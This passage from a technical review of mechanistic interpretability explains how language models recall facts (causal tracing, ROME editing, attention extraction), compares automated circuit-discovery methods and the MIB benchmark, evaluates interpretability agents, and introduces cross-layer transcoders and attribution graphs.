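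A second experiment tested whether the MLP layers contribute to recall or are only located where it happens. Meng and colleagues restored the residual stream at one layer but kept all the MLP outputs at that position at their noised values. Restoring the lowest layers then had almost no effect, while restoring higher layers worked about as well as before. Fixing the attention outputs instead did not produce this difference between layers. Restoring an early layer therefore helps only if the middle MLP layers can process the restored vector, which is stronger evidence that they contribute to recall than the recovery figures alone.

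The results behind these averages vary a lot between facts. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, restoring the state at "Mitsubishi" helped most, while restoring it at "Electric" slightly lowered the answer's probability on balance. When the best layer was chosen separately for each prompt, restoring the state at the subject's last token raised the answer's probability to 19.5% on average. No fixed layer did as well, so the best layer differs between facts. The height of the MLP peak is also uncertain, because Zhang and Nanda found a much lower peak in the same model when they replaced words instead of adding noise.

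### From the subject to the answer

Causal tracing shows where restoring information brings back the answer, but not how the information gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, using about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They blocked attention from the last token to chosen earlier tokens by setting the attention scores to minus infinity, which made their softmax weights zero. They did this in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because information blocked in one layer could get through in the next.

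Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. It also peaked earlier when the relation came before the subject in the sentence. From this and further experiments, Geva and colleagues proposed that factual recall happens in three steps.

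First, the model adds related information to its representation of the subject. The researchers applied the logit lens to the subject's last token and measured what share of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Zeroing the outputs of ten early MLP layers at that position cut this share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

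Second, information about the relation moves to the last token. Third, the last token attends to the enriched subject and extracts the attribute that fits the relation. The researchers found this third step by decoding what each layer's attention added at the last token. For 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL, the model's answer was the top decoded token in at least one layer, compared with 31.3% for the MLP outputs. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the attention figure to 30.2%.

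The heads select the answer from many candidates in the subject vector, rather than just passing on the subject's most prominent attribute. When attention produced the answer as its top token, that answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the decoded subject vector, out of roughly 50,000 tokens. Feeding the later attention layers subject vectors from early in the model reduced extraction by up to half, so the third step depends on the first.

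The evidence that attention extracts the answer is good, but it leaves almost a third of the prompts unexplained. In 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the answer was among the ten tokens that some head's OV matrix, applied on its own to one of the subject's tokens, promoted most. Some facts therefore seem to be stored at least partly in the attention weights, which complicates the idea that MLP layers store them. The measure of enrichment counts any word associated with the subject, so it can't show that the model has retrieved the particular fact it needs.

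### Several contributions that add up

In the three-step account, the last token uses the relation to select one attribute of the subject. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that much of this selection happens by addition instead. They studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mostly in Pythia-2.8B. Because a head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, they could split its direct contribution to the answer's logit into a part from the subject and a part from the relation.

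They called a head a subject head if the first part was on average more than ten times the second, and a relation head if the reverse was true. Subject heads promote attributes of the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Relation heads promote many countries, largely regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both. The MLP layers at the last token mostly promote the whole category, as relation heads do.

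A made-up example shows why the sum works better than its parts. The numbers are contributions to each token's logit.

| Source | "Italy" | "Rome" | "Spain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Relation heads and MLP layers | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Probability | 74% | 16% | 10% |

The subject heads promote both "Italy" and "Rome", and the other components promote both "Italy" and "Spain", so "Italy" is the only answer that gets support from both.

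The best evidence that these sources are separate is that some heads promote the wrong kind of fact. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still promotes "basketball", although the answer should be a country. If the model first used the relation to select a single attribute, this head should not promote "basketball". Patching the top relation heads also did not reduce performance on average, which suggests that their output doesn't depend on the subject.

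The separation isn't complete, because the relation can still influence where some subject heads attend, and preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. The researchers used a small set of handwritten facts and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten tokens. Their result refines the third step of Geva and colleagues' account. The last token draws on an enriched representation of the subject, but the heads that do this often retrieve more than the requested attribute, and other components help determine which attribute the model outputs.

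Chughtai and colleagues also suggest that this mechanism helps explain the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". Enriching A and extracting B works in only one direction. They describe their evidence for this explanation as indirect.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

If middle MLP layers store facts, changing their weights should change what the model recalls. Meng and colleagues tested this with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second matrix $W$ of an MLP layer as a memory that turns a key vector, which identifies the subject, into a value vector, which holds its properties. To link the key $k_*$ for "Space Needle" to a new value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", they replace $W$ with

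$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it keeps the change small for other subjects.

After Meng and colleagues edited one layer of GPT-2 XL, the model preferred the false answer to the true one in nearly every test case and in 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects whose answer should not have changed, it preferred the true answer 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before the edit. On average, edits worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, as causal tracing had suggested. The researchers took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

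In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing and editing fact by fact rather than on average. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. Many facts had their strongest tracing effect outside layers 4 to 9, the range editing methods usually change. If tracing shows where to edit, ROME's success at a layer should rise with the tracing effect there. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success across facts and layers, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

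ROME's near-perfect success leaves little variation for tracing to predict. It achieved 99% of the possible increase in the false answer's probability at layer 6, and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But tracing also predicted little for other editing methods and for other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these experiments the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more to explain, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the researchers trained the model to give the right answer despite a noised subject, which is almost the same task as causal tracing.

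These results refute the assumption that the best layer to edit is the one where tracing locates the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override information from other layers. For example, if layers 16 to 20 together add 5 to the logit of "Seattle", an edit at layer 6 that adds 15 to the logit of "Paris" will outweigh them, even if layer 6 originally contributed nothing to the fact. This fits the evidence that many middle layers are partly interchangeable.

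The results are compatible with causal tracing as a description of normal recall. Restoring the subject's last token in the middle layers still brings back the answer, and the model still needs its MLP layers to use that information. Hase and colleagues think that tracing correctly identifies where these representations carry facts, and that whether an edit works is a separate question. A successful edit can't confirm where a fact is located.

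Wang and Veitch (2025) go further in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, arguing that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behaviour. They developed a way to find the best possible edit at any location. In one example, edits at random locations changed the behaviour as effectively as training the whole model. Such evidence would at least require showing that the same edit fails elsewhere.

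### A geometric alternative to stored pairs

ROME treats an MLP layer as a list of stored pairs, so the layer has to grow with the number of facts. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes another possibility, in which the subject's vector already contains its attributes and the MLP layer only selects one.

Suppose each attribute has a code of zeros and ones. The vector for "Colosseum" holds the code for Italy, 1 0 1, in a block for countries, and the code for Rome, 0 1 1, in a block for cities. To answer a prompt about the country, the MLP layer subtracts 1 from every number outside the country block and then replaces negative numbers with zero. The city block becomes 0 0 0, and the country block stays 1 0 1. The layer can do this for any subject without storing any facts about it.

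For $N$ subjects with $R$ relations each, Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer of this kind can store every fact with vectors of

$$d = 6R\log N + 1$$

dimensions and an MLP layer whose width also grows only with $R \log N$. The total number of parameters is about the same as in a model that stores pairs, because each subject needs its own vector. The facts have moved from the MLP weights to the embedding table.

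To see whether training finds this solution, the researchers trained small models on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations, 128 dimensions were enough for a model that could learn its embeddings, but a model with embeddings frozen at random values needed at least 512. They then froze a trained MLP layer, invented new facts, and built subject vectors to encode them. The layer retrieved many of the new facts without retraining, which a list of the old facts could not do.

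When the vectors were too small to hold everything, 78–84% of the models' wrong answers were other attributes of the right subject, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. Subject heads in Pythia similarly promote "basketball" when the prompt asks for a country, though nobody has shown that the two behaviors have the same cause.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. For each relation, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a linear map to predict the answer from the residual stream at the subject's last token. On Wikipedia facts that the models could recall, the map ranked the right token first 53–55% of the time in two Llama models and Qwen3-14B, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer. These results show that a linear map can often extract the attributes, but not that the models extract them this way.

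The maps worked best about three quarters of the way through the models and less well on the input embeddings. In a real model, an embedding table can't hold all the facts about "Space Needle" because the name takes several tokens, so some layers have to build the enriched vector. Early MLP layers remain the leading candidates. The theory is compatible with subject enrichment, but it explains later MLP layers differently, since they could select facts without storing them.

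### Differences between model families

Most of the original experiments used GPT-style models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), Choe, Cho and colleagues repeated causal tracing on 17 models, with 100 facts each. In most GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early MLP outputs at the subject's last token had the largest effect. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect, and in Qwen-2.5-1.5B it had a larger effect than restoring early MLP outputs. The researchers conclude that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention layers.

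A second test supports the opposite conclusion. Choe and colleagues restored the residual stream but held the attention or MLP output at its noised value in one layer, the one where the effect was most concentrated.

| Model | Effect lost without attention | Effect lost without MLP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |

By this measure, Qwen depends on its MLP layers about as much as LLaMA does. The researchers think the test underestimates attention, because information can take other routes when one is blocked. They rely more on a third test, in which zeroing five early attention layers in Qwen greatly reduced how many subject-related words they could decode.

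However, the third test can't distinguish storing a fact from supplying what another layer needs to look it up. If early attention gathers information about who or what the subject is, and MLP layers then retrieve the facts, zeroing attention would do the same damage as if attention stored the facts. This explanation, which nobody has tested directly, would account for all three results. Restoring attention would help because it gives the MLP layers a clean subject, and holding attention fixed would do little because the restored residual stream already contains that subject. The pattern also appeared with single-token subjects, so attention must do more than join the pieces of a name, but it could still be passing on the token's identity.

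The results don't divide neatly by model family either. Zeroing early attention did the most damage in LLaMA-3.2-3B, as it did in Qwen, and early attention also contributed sizeably in GPT-2 Large. No single design choice that Choe and colleagues examined explains the difference, including MLP size, vocabulary size and grouped-query attention, which LLaMA and Qwen share.

Later tracing work supports a smaller difference. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in four models, including a Qwen model and two models that fill in masked words using text on both sides, LLaDA and Dream. All four had an early site at the subject's last token, mainly in the MLP layers, and a late site at the answer's position, mainly in attention. Early attention also contributed, but less, in Qwen and in Dream, which started from Qwen's weights. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found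 the same two sites in every language model it tested, with both attention and MLP layers active at each.

"Too Late to Recall" also shows that when a picture identified the subject, only the late site was active in LLaVA-style models, which add image input to an existing language model. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both sites for pictures as well as text. The early site therefore depends on the subject arriving in a form that the early layers can use.

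There is less evidence on how the relation reaches the end of the prompt in newer models. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained linear classifiers to recognise which of five relations a text expressed, using the model's activity just before it named the second entity. In three LLaMA 3 models and Qwen3-4B, classifiers that used the separate contributions of attention heads were 90–91% accurate. Those that used only what the heads took from the last token of the first entity, the subject, were about 65% accurate. Much of the information about the relation therefore came from other words, as the second step of Geva and colleagues' account predicts.

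Accuracy varied between relations. On a harder test with 16 relations and LLaMA-3.1-8B, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99% for the constellation a star belongs to but 40% for "part of". Relations were harder to recognise when they had many possible answers or when their signal was spread over many heads. These results describe what a classifier can read from the heads, and Popovič and Färber stress that the results don't explain the model's own computation.

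The two sites, and the need for early-to-middle MLP layers at the first site, are the parts of the account that hold best across model families. GPT, LLaMA and Qwen models all show both, although the exact layers and the contribution of early attention differ. The evidence for the movement of the relation is causal in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but only correlational in LLaMA 3 and Qwen3. The additive mechanism is the least widely tested part, since Chughtai and colleagues studied it mainly in one Pythia model and only briefly checked it in other Pythia models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. None of the experiments on pretrained models establishes that any family stores its facts only, or even mainly, in MLP weights.

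## Automated circuit search and its benchmarks

Wang and colleagues found the name circuit by hand, using the results so far to choose which paths to patch next. This is slow even in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges when a head's query, key and value count as separate inputs. CodeLlama-13B, a model for writing code, has about 3.9 million edges. Testing an edge takes at least one run of the model, and the result can depend on which other edges have already been removed.

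Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divided the usual manual work into three steps. Researchers choose a behaviour, along with prompts and a metric. They then decide what counts as a node, and finally patch repeatedly to remove whatever isn't needed for the behaviour. Their method automates only the last step, so researchers still have to work out what the remaining components do.

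### ACDC: removing one edge at a time

The method, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), works backwards from the logits:

1. Run the model on counterfactual prompts and save every component's output.
2. Starting at the logits, pick an edge into the current node and replace what it carries with the saved value.
3. Run the original prompts and measure the KL divergence between the full model's output and the reduced graph's.
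4. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold $\tau$, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. Repeat for the node's other edges, then for each earlier node.

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.01 and the divergence is currently 0.100. If removing an edge raises the divergence to 0.104, ACDC leaves the edge out and uses 0.104 as the baseline for the next edge. A hundred such removals would add 0.4 to the divergence, even though each adds less than $\tau$.

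On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where GPT-2 small should give a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges. Earlier manual work had already found all 68, and they included all five types of component in the published circuit. But ACDC tends to miss components that work against the right answer. In the name task, it found none of the negative name movers using the logit difference, and found them using KL divergence only at very small thresholds. Results also varied with the metric, the replacement activations and, in one case, the order in which ACDC tested the edges.

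### Edge attribution patching: estimating every edge at once

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these separate tests with an estimate from gradients. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the change in a metric $M$ as

$$\Delta M \approx (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v M$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original and counterfactual prompts, and $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to the input of $v$ on the original prompt. One run on each prompt gives all the outputs, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. EAP then ranks the edges by the size of their scores and keeps the top ones.

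Suppose an edge carries (2, 1) on the original prompt and (0.5, 1) on the counterfactual one, and the gradient of the logit difference is (0.8, −0.3). The score is −1.5 × 0.8 + 0 × (−0.3) = −1.2. If the logit difference was 3, EAP predicts that patching this edge would lower it to 1.8.

The prediction is exact only if the metric changes linearly. In a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak relationship between EAP's scores and the results of real patching ($R^2$ = 0.27), and EAP overestimated effects by a factor of about two. It still matched published circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. A ranking can be useful despite large errors if the most important edges score well above the rest. The match improved further when Syed and colleagues ran ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept.

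### EAP-IG: averaging the gradient

A gradient can also be zero at an edge that matters, a problem called saturation. Suppose a component's output equals its input up to 1 and stays at 1 for anything larger. An edge supplies an input of 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one, so patching lowers the output from 1 to 0. But a small change to an input of 3 doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero and so is the edge's EAP score.

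Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed it with EAP-IG, where "IG" stands for integrated gradients. The method blends the token embeddings of the two prompts, $s$ and $s'$, in $m$ steps and averages the gradients:

$$\Delta M \approx (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v M\Big(s' + \tfrac{k}{m}(s - s')\Big)$$

If the edge's value in the example rises in proportion to the blend, its values at five steps are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first step and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2 and the score is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. The true effect is −1, and more steps would bring the estimate closer. Hanna and colleagues used five steps, so the method can take up to five times as long as EAP.

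On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. The gap was largest on tasks such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet", where EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer too low. A circuit can therefore share most of its nodes with a published one and still be unfaithful because it lacks a single edge, which is why Hanna and colleagues recommend measuring faithfulness directly.

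In the name task, circuits from EAP and from EAP-IG, which uses better gradients, levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when scored by the logit difference, while circuits built from real patching scores passed 0.8.

### Edge Pruning and DiscoGP: learning a mask

EAP and EAP-IG score each edge as if all the others were intact. Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, chooses the edges together. It freezes the model's weights and gives each edge from $j$ to $i$ an adjustable mask $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1. Component $i$ then computes

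$$y_i = f_i\Big(\sum_{j<i} \big[z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j\big]\Big)$$

where $y_j$ is the output of $j$ in the masked run and $\tilde{y}_j$ is its output on the counterfactual prompt. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to keep the output close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes the number of open edges towards a target. At the end, each mask becomes 0 or 1. Because every component now receives its own mixture of inputs, the computer has to store earlier outputs separately instead of as one running sum, which takes more memory.

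Bhaskar and colleagues compared the methods on the name task in GPT-2 small, keeping about 3.4% of the edges. For scale, choosing between the two names at random would give a KL divergence of about 0.69.

| Method | Divergence, 200 examples | Time | Divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | Too slow to run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
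| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

The comparison somewhat favours Edge Pruning, which trains directly on the divergence used to score it. EAP can't use this divergence because its gradient is zero when the model is intact. But the researchers tested on separate examples, and the gap between the methods is large. They also applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B on logic expressions such as "(not False) and True", using 32 high-end GPUs. The resulting circuit of 1,041 edges was 79.25% accurate, compared with 82% for the full model.

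*Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) introduces DiscoGP, which learns masks for individual weights as well as edges. Its training objective favors small circuits that give the full model's answer and whose removal leaves the rest of the model doing no better than chance. DiscoGP sets whatever it removes to zero because, Yu and colleagues argue, replacement activations can still contain information about the prompt. They found that circuits from ACDC and from manual work often performed near chance under this stricter test.

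That result may be partly due to the disruption that zero ablation itself causes. The second part of the objective is also weaker evidence than it looks, because removing a component that every task needs, such as the first MLP layer, would reduce the rest of the model to chance performance even if the circuit missed much of what is specific to the task.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* credits DiscoGP with the best reported performance, but *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) notes that DiscoGP's use of zero ablation makes it hard to compare with other methods. The 2025 paper also found that EAP and Edge Pruning kept every MLP layer on every task it tested, so a circuit with few edges can still contain many large, unexplained components.

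### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Developers first tested each of these methods on tasks and metrics they had chosen themselves. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It has four tasks: the name task, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, each used on tasks it can do reasonably well. The benchmark also includes a small model trained to carry out the name task with a known circuit.

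The benchmark scores a method across many circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

CPR measures how well a method finds components that help the task, and higher is better. CMD measures how far a method's circuits are from matching the full model, so 0 is best. If a circuit reaches a faithfulness of 1.2 by leaving out harmful heads, this improves the method's CPR but worsens its CMD. For the model with a known circuit, the score is the chance that the method ranks an edge in the circuit above an edge outside it.

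The table gives some of the CMD results, with the known-circuit score in the last column.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | Harder science, Llama-3.1 | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Real patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
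| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Learned edge mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | 0.74 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average on both CPR and CMD, but its lead over plain EAP was small. Its mean CMD over the 11 combinations of task and model was 0.068, compared with 0.075 for EAP, and most of the difference came from Qwen on the name task. Real patching did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2 small. It is slow, so Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples, and the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing thousands together.

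Methods that scored whole heads and MLP layers did much worse than methods that scored edges, because including a node also includes all its outgoing edges. The baselines didn't include ACDC, Edge Pruning or DiscoGP. The learned mask in the table comes from another method, uniform gradient sampling, which needed too much memory for the larger models.

Researchers can submit new methods to a public leaderboard. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that two strategies worked particularly well in a competition based on the benchmark: combining several methods, and filtering out components whose estimated contribution was unstable.

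### Learning how to search

All these methods need a new search for each behaviour. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a single reusable search policy for GPT-2 small. EAP-IG first narrows the graph to 3,000 edges. At each step, the policy then removes up to 30 edges, cuts all of a component's remaining outgoing edges, or stops. It earns reward for removing edges and loses reward if faithfulness falls below a target.

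Khadka trained the policy on 12 behaviours, all variants of three tasks, and tested it on seven others. Without further training, the policy found circuits for the new behaviours that had between 480 and 1,175 edges and included most of the heads named in earlier studies. The table compares the final circuits with those of ACDC and EAP-IG at a faithfulness of at least 0.9. Khadka trained the policy further on the last two behaviours before this comparison.

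| Behaviour | ACDC edges | ACDC runs | EAP-IG edges | MechRL edges | MechRL runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 211 | 11,918 | 1,000 | 1,123 | 2,528 |
| Giving a later year | 84 | 4,383 | 100 | 464 | 2,529 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 163 | 6,590 | 700 | 440 | 2,539 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | 7,682 | Target not reached | 290 | 2,446 |

The run count for MechRL excludes training, which took about 600,000 runs, plus roughly 40,000 for each new behaviour that received extra training. ACDC therefore needed fewer runs for those behaviours, and it usually found smaller circuits. But at equal size, the policy's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP-IG's top-ranked edges on nine of ten behaviours, so the policy had learned something beyond the ranking it started from. Khadka presents the work as evidence that a search procedure can transfer to new behaviours and does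 not claim that it saves computation.

### From a subgraph to an explanation

In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) used these tools to study how models tell that "The victim was examined by the" calls for a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" calls for a thing or event. Their metric was the average logit of over 400 nouns for people minus the average for a similar number of inanimate nouns. They ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, using only the sentence pairs that each model got right (45–50% of the total).

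For each model, they kept the smallest circuit that reached 85% faithfulness. Qwen's circuit contained 1.74% of the model's edges, and the other models' circuits contained 7–13%. Random circuits of the same size recovered almost nothing. Ablating just the 20 highest-ranked edges brought faithfulness below 0.1 in every model. This is partly expected because the two prompts differ only in the verb, and a top-ranked edge carries the embeddings into the first MLP layer, so patching it is close to changing the verb.

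The search identified which connections carry the difference, but Punzo and colleagues needed other methods to suggest what the components do. The verbs already formed two groups in the earliest residual stream. The first MLP layer contributed little directly to the choice between people and things, while later MLP layers contributed more. The researchers call this account preliminary and have not identified the features involved. The circuits transferred better to some related tasks than to others.

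Language models can now attempt this second stage too. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits. The agent ran its own patching, logit-lens and attention experiments, averaging 14 tool calls per component, and then described each component's role. GPT-5 compared these descriptions with the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than the same model answering in one pass from a fixed set of results.

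Agreement with published work was a poor test. When researchers asked Claude about the name circuit without running any experiments, it gave the correct layer and number for the three name movers, four S-inhibition heads and four induction heads. It also named two duplicate-token heads that the original paper doesn't put in that class. To see how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy fell sharply only when more than 70% of the mixture was shuffled. The agent therefore used the evidence to some extent, but its steady performance at lower noise levels could come from memory or from patterns that remained in the noisy data.

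The published labels can also be wrong. One head in Pythia-160M had been labelled a previous-token head, but on 150 ordinary texts it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent would lose points for describing this head more accurately than the label does.

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a score that needs no human labels. They swap the QK or OV matrices of two heads and measure how much the model's output changes, assuming that heads with the same function should be interchangeable. On the name circuit, the published groups scored 0.21, random groups −0.28 and the agent's groups 0.03 on average. The score tests only whether the heads in a group belong together, so a sensible group with a wrong description could still score well.

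## Tracing features through a replacement model

Automated searches can find the edges that matter for a task, but most of the nodes they return are whole heads and MLP layers. A head can do several unrelated things, like the line-width head that Luger and colleagues studied with HeadVis, and one behaviour can span several heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained 100,000 features to imitate an attention layer, and let each feature combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they limited every feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. They present this as early work, but it suggests heads aren't the basic units of the model's computation.

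Neurons are smaller, but superposition makes them poor units too. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore built their graphs from features, which they extracted with transcoders instead of sparse autoencoders. A transcoder takes an MLP layer's input and predicts its output, so its features can stand in for the layer's computation. Researchers can then trace a path through these features without dealing with the non-linear function inside the MLP.

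### Cross-layer transcoders

An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream that layer $\ell$ reads, the features' activity $a^\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

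JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. Training minimises

$$\sum_\ell \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell,i} \tanh\big(c\,\lVert w_i^\ell \rVert\, a_i^\ell\big)$$

where $y^\ell$ is the real MLP output and $w_i^\ell$ joins together everything that feature $i$ writes. The second term charges for each active feature. Because tanh levels off, a few strongly active features cost less than many weak ones.

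Models often amplify the same information in layer after layer, and transcoders trained separately for each layer represent this as a chain of near-copies. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer transcoder reduced these to features in layer 1.

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model, and with up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the research model had a reconstruction error of about 11.5% and an average of 88 active features per token. The largest for Haiku had an error of about 21.7% and an average of 235 active features. When the researchers replaced the output of every MLP layer in the 18-layer model with the transcoder's output, the top token stayed the same on 50% of prompts. They had left out tokens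 that the model predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence, so the figure would be higher on ordinary text. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a replacement of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, on a different set of prompts.

### From a replacement model to a graph

Reconstruction errors compound when each layer works from the imperfect output of the last. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They fix the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at the values the original model had on that prompt, and add back the transcoder's error at each layer. The local replacement model then has exactly the same output as the original, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only on that prompt. The match isn't evidence that the features are right, because the error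 terms would guarantee it even for a useless transcoder.

The only non-linear steps left are the features' thresholds. The direct contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is then

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} e_t^\top J_\ell\, d_s^\ell$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activity, $d_s^\ell$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the direction the target reads. The matrix $J_\ell$ carries a vector from the source's position to the target's, along every route through the residual stream and the OV matrices of the heads. A feature's value before its threshold is the sum of its incoming edges.

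These edges make up the attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's token embeddings, the active features, the error terms and the likely output tokens. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing stops there.

A made-up graph has three nodes: a "Texas" feature, a "say Austin" feature and the logit of "Austin". The Texas feature writes to two layers before the "say Austin" feature reads the result, so the edge between the two features has a weight of 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

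| Edge | Source activity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas → say Austin | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| say Austin → logit | 1.6 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Texas → logit | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

With a threshold of 1, "say Austin" has an activity of 1.6, and the logit is 3.2 + 1.0 = 4.2. Halving the Texas feature would leave "say Austin" with an input of 0.8, below the threshold, so the logit would fall to 0.5 rather than the 2.1 predicted from the edges. The edges account exactly for the values on this prompt, but predictions from them can be wrong after a large change.

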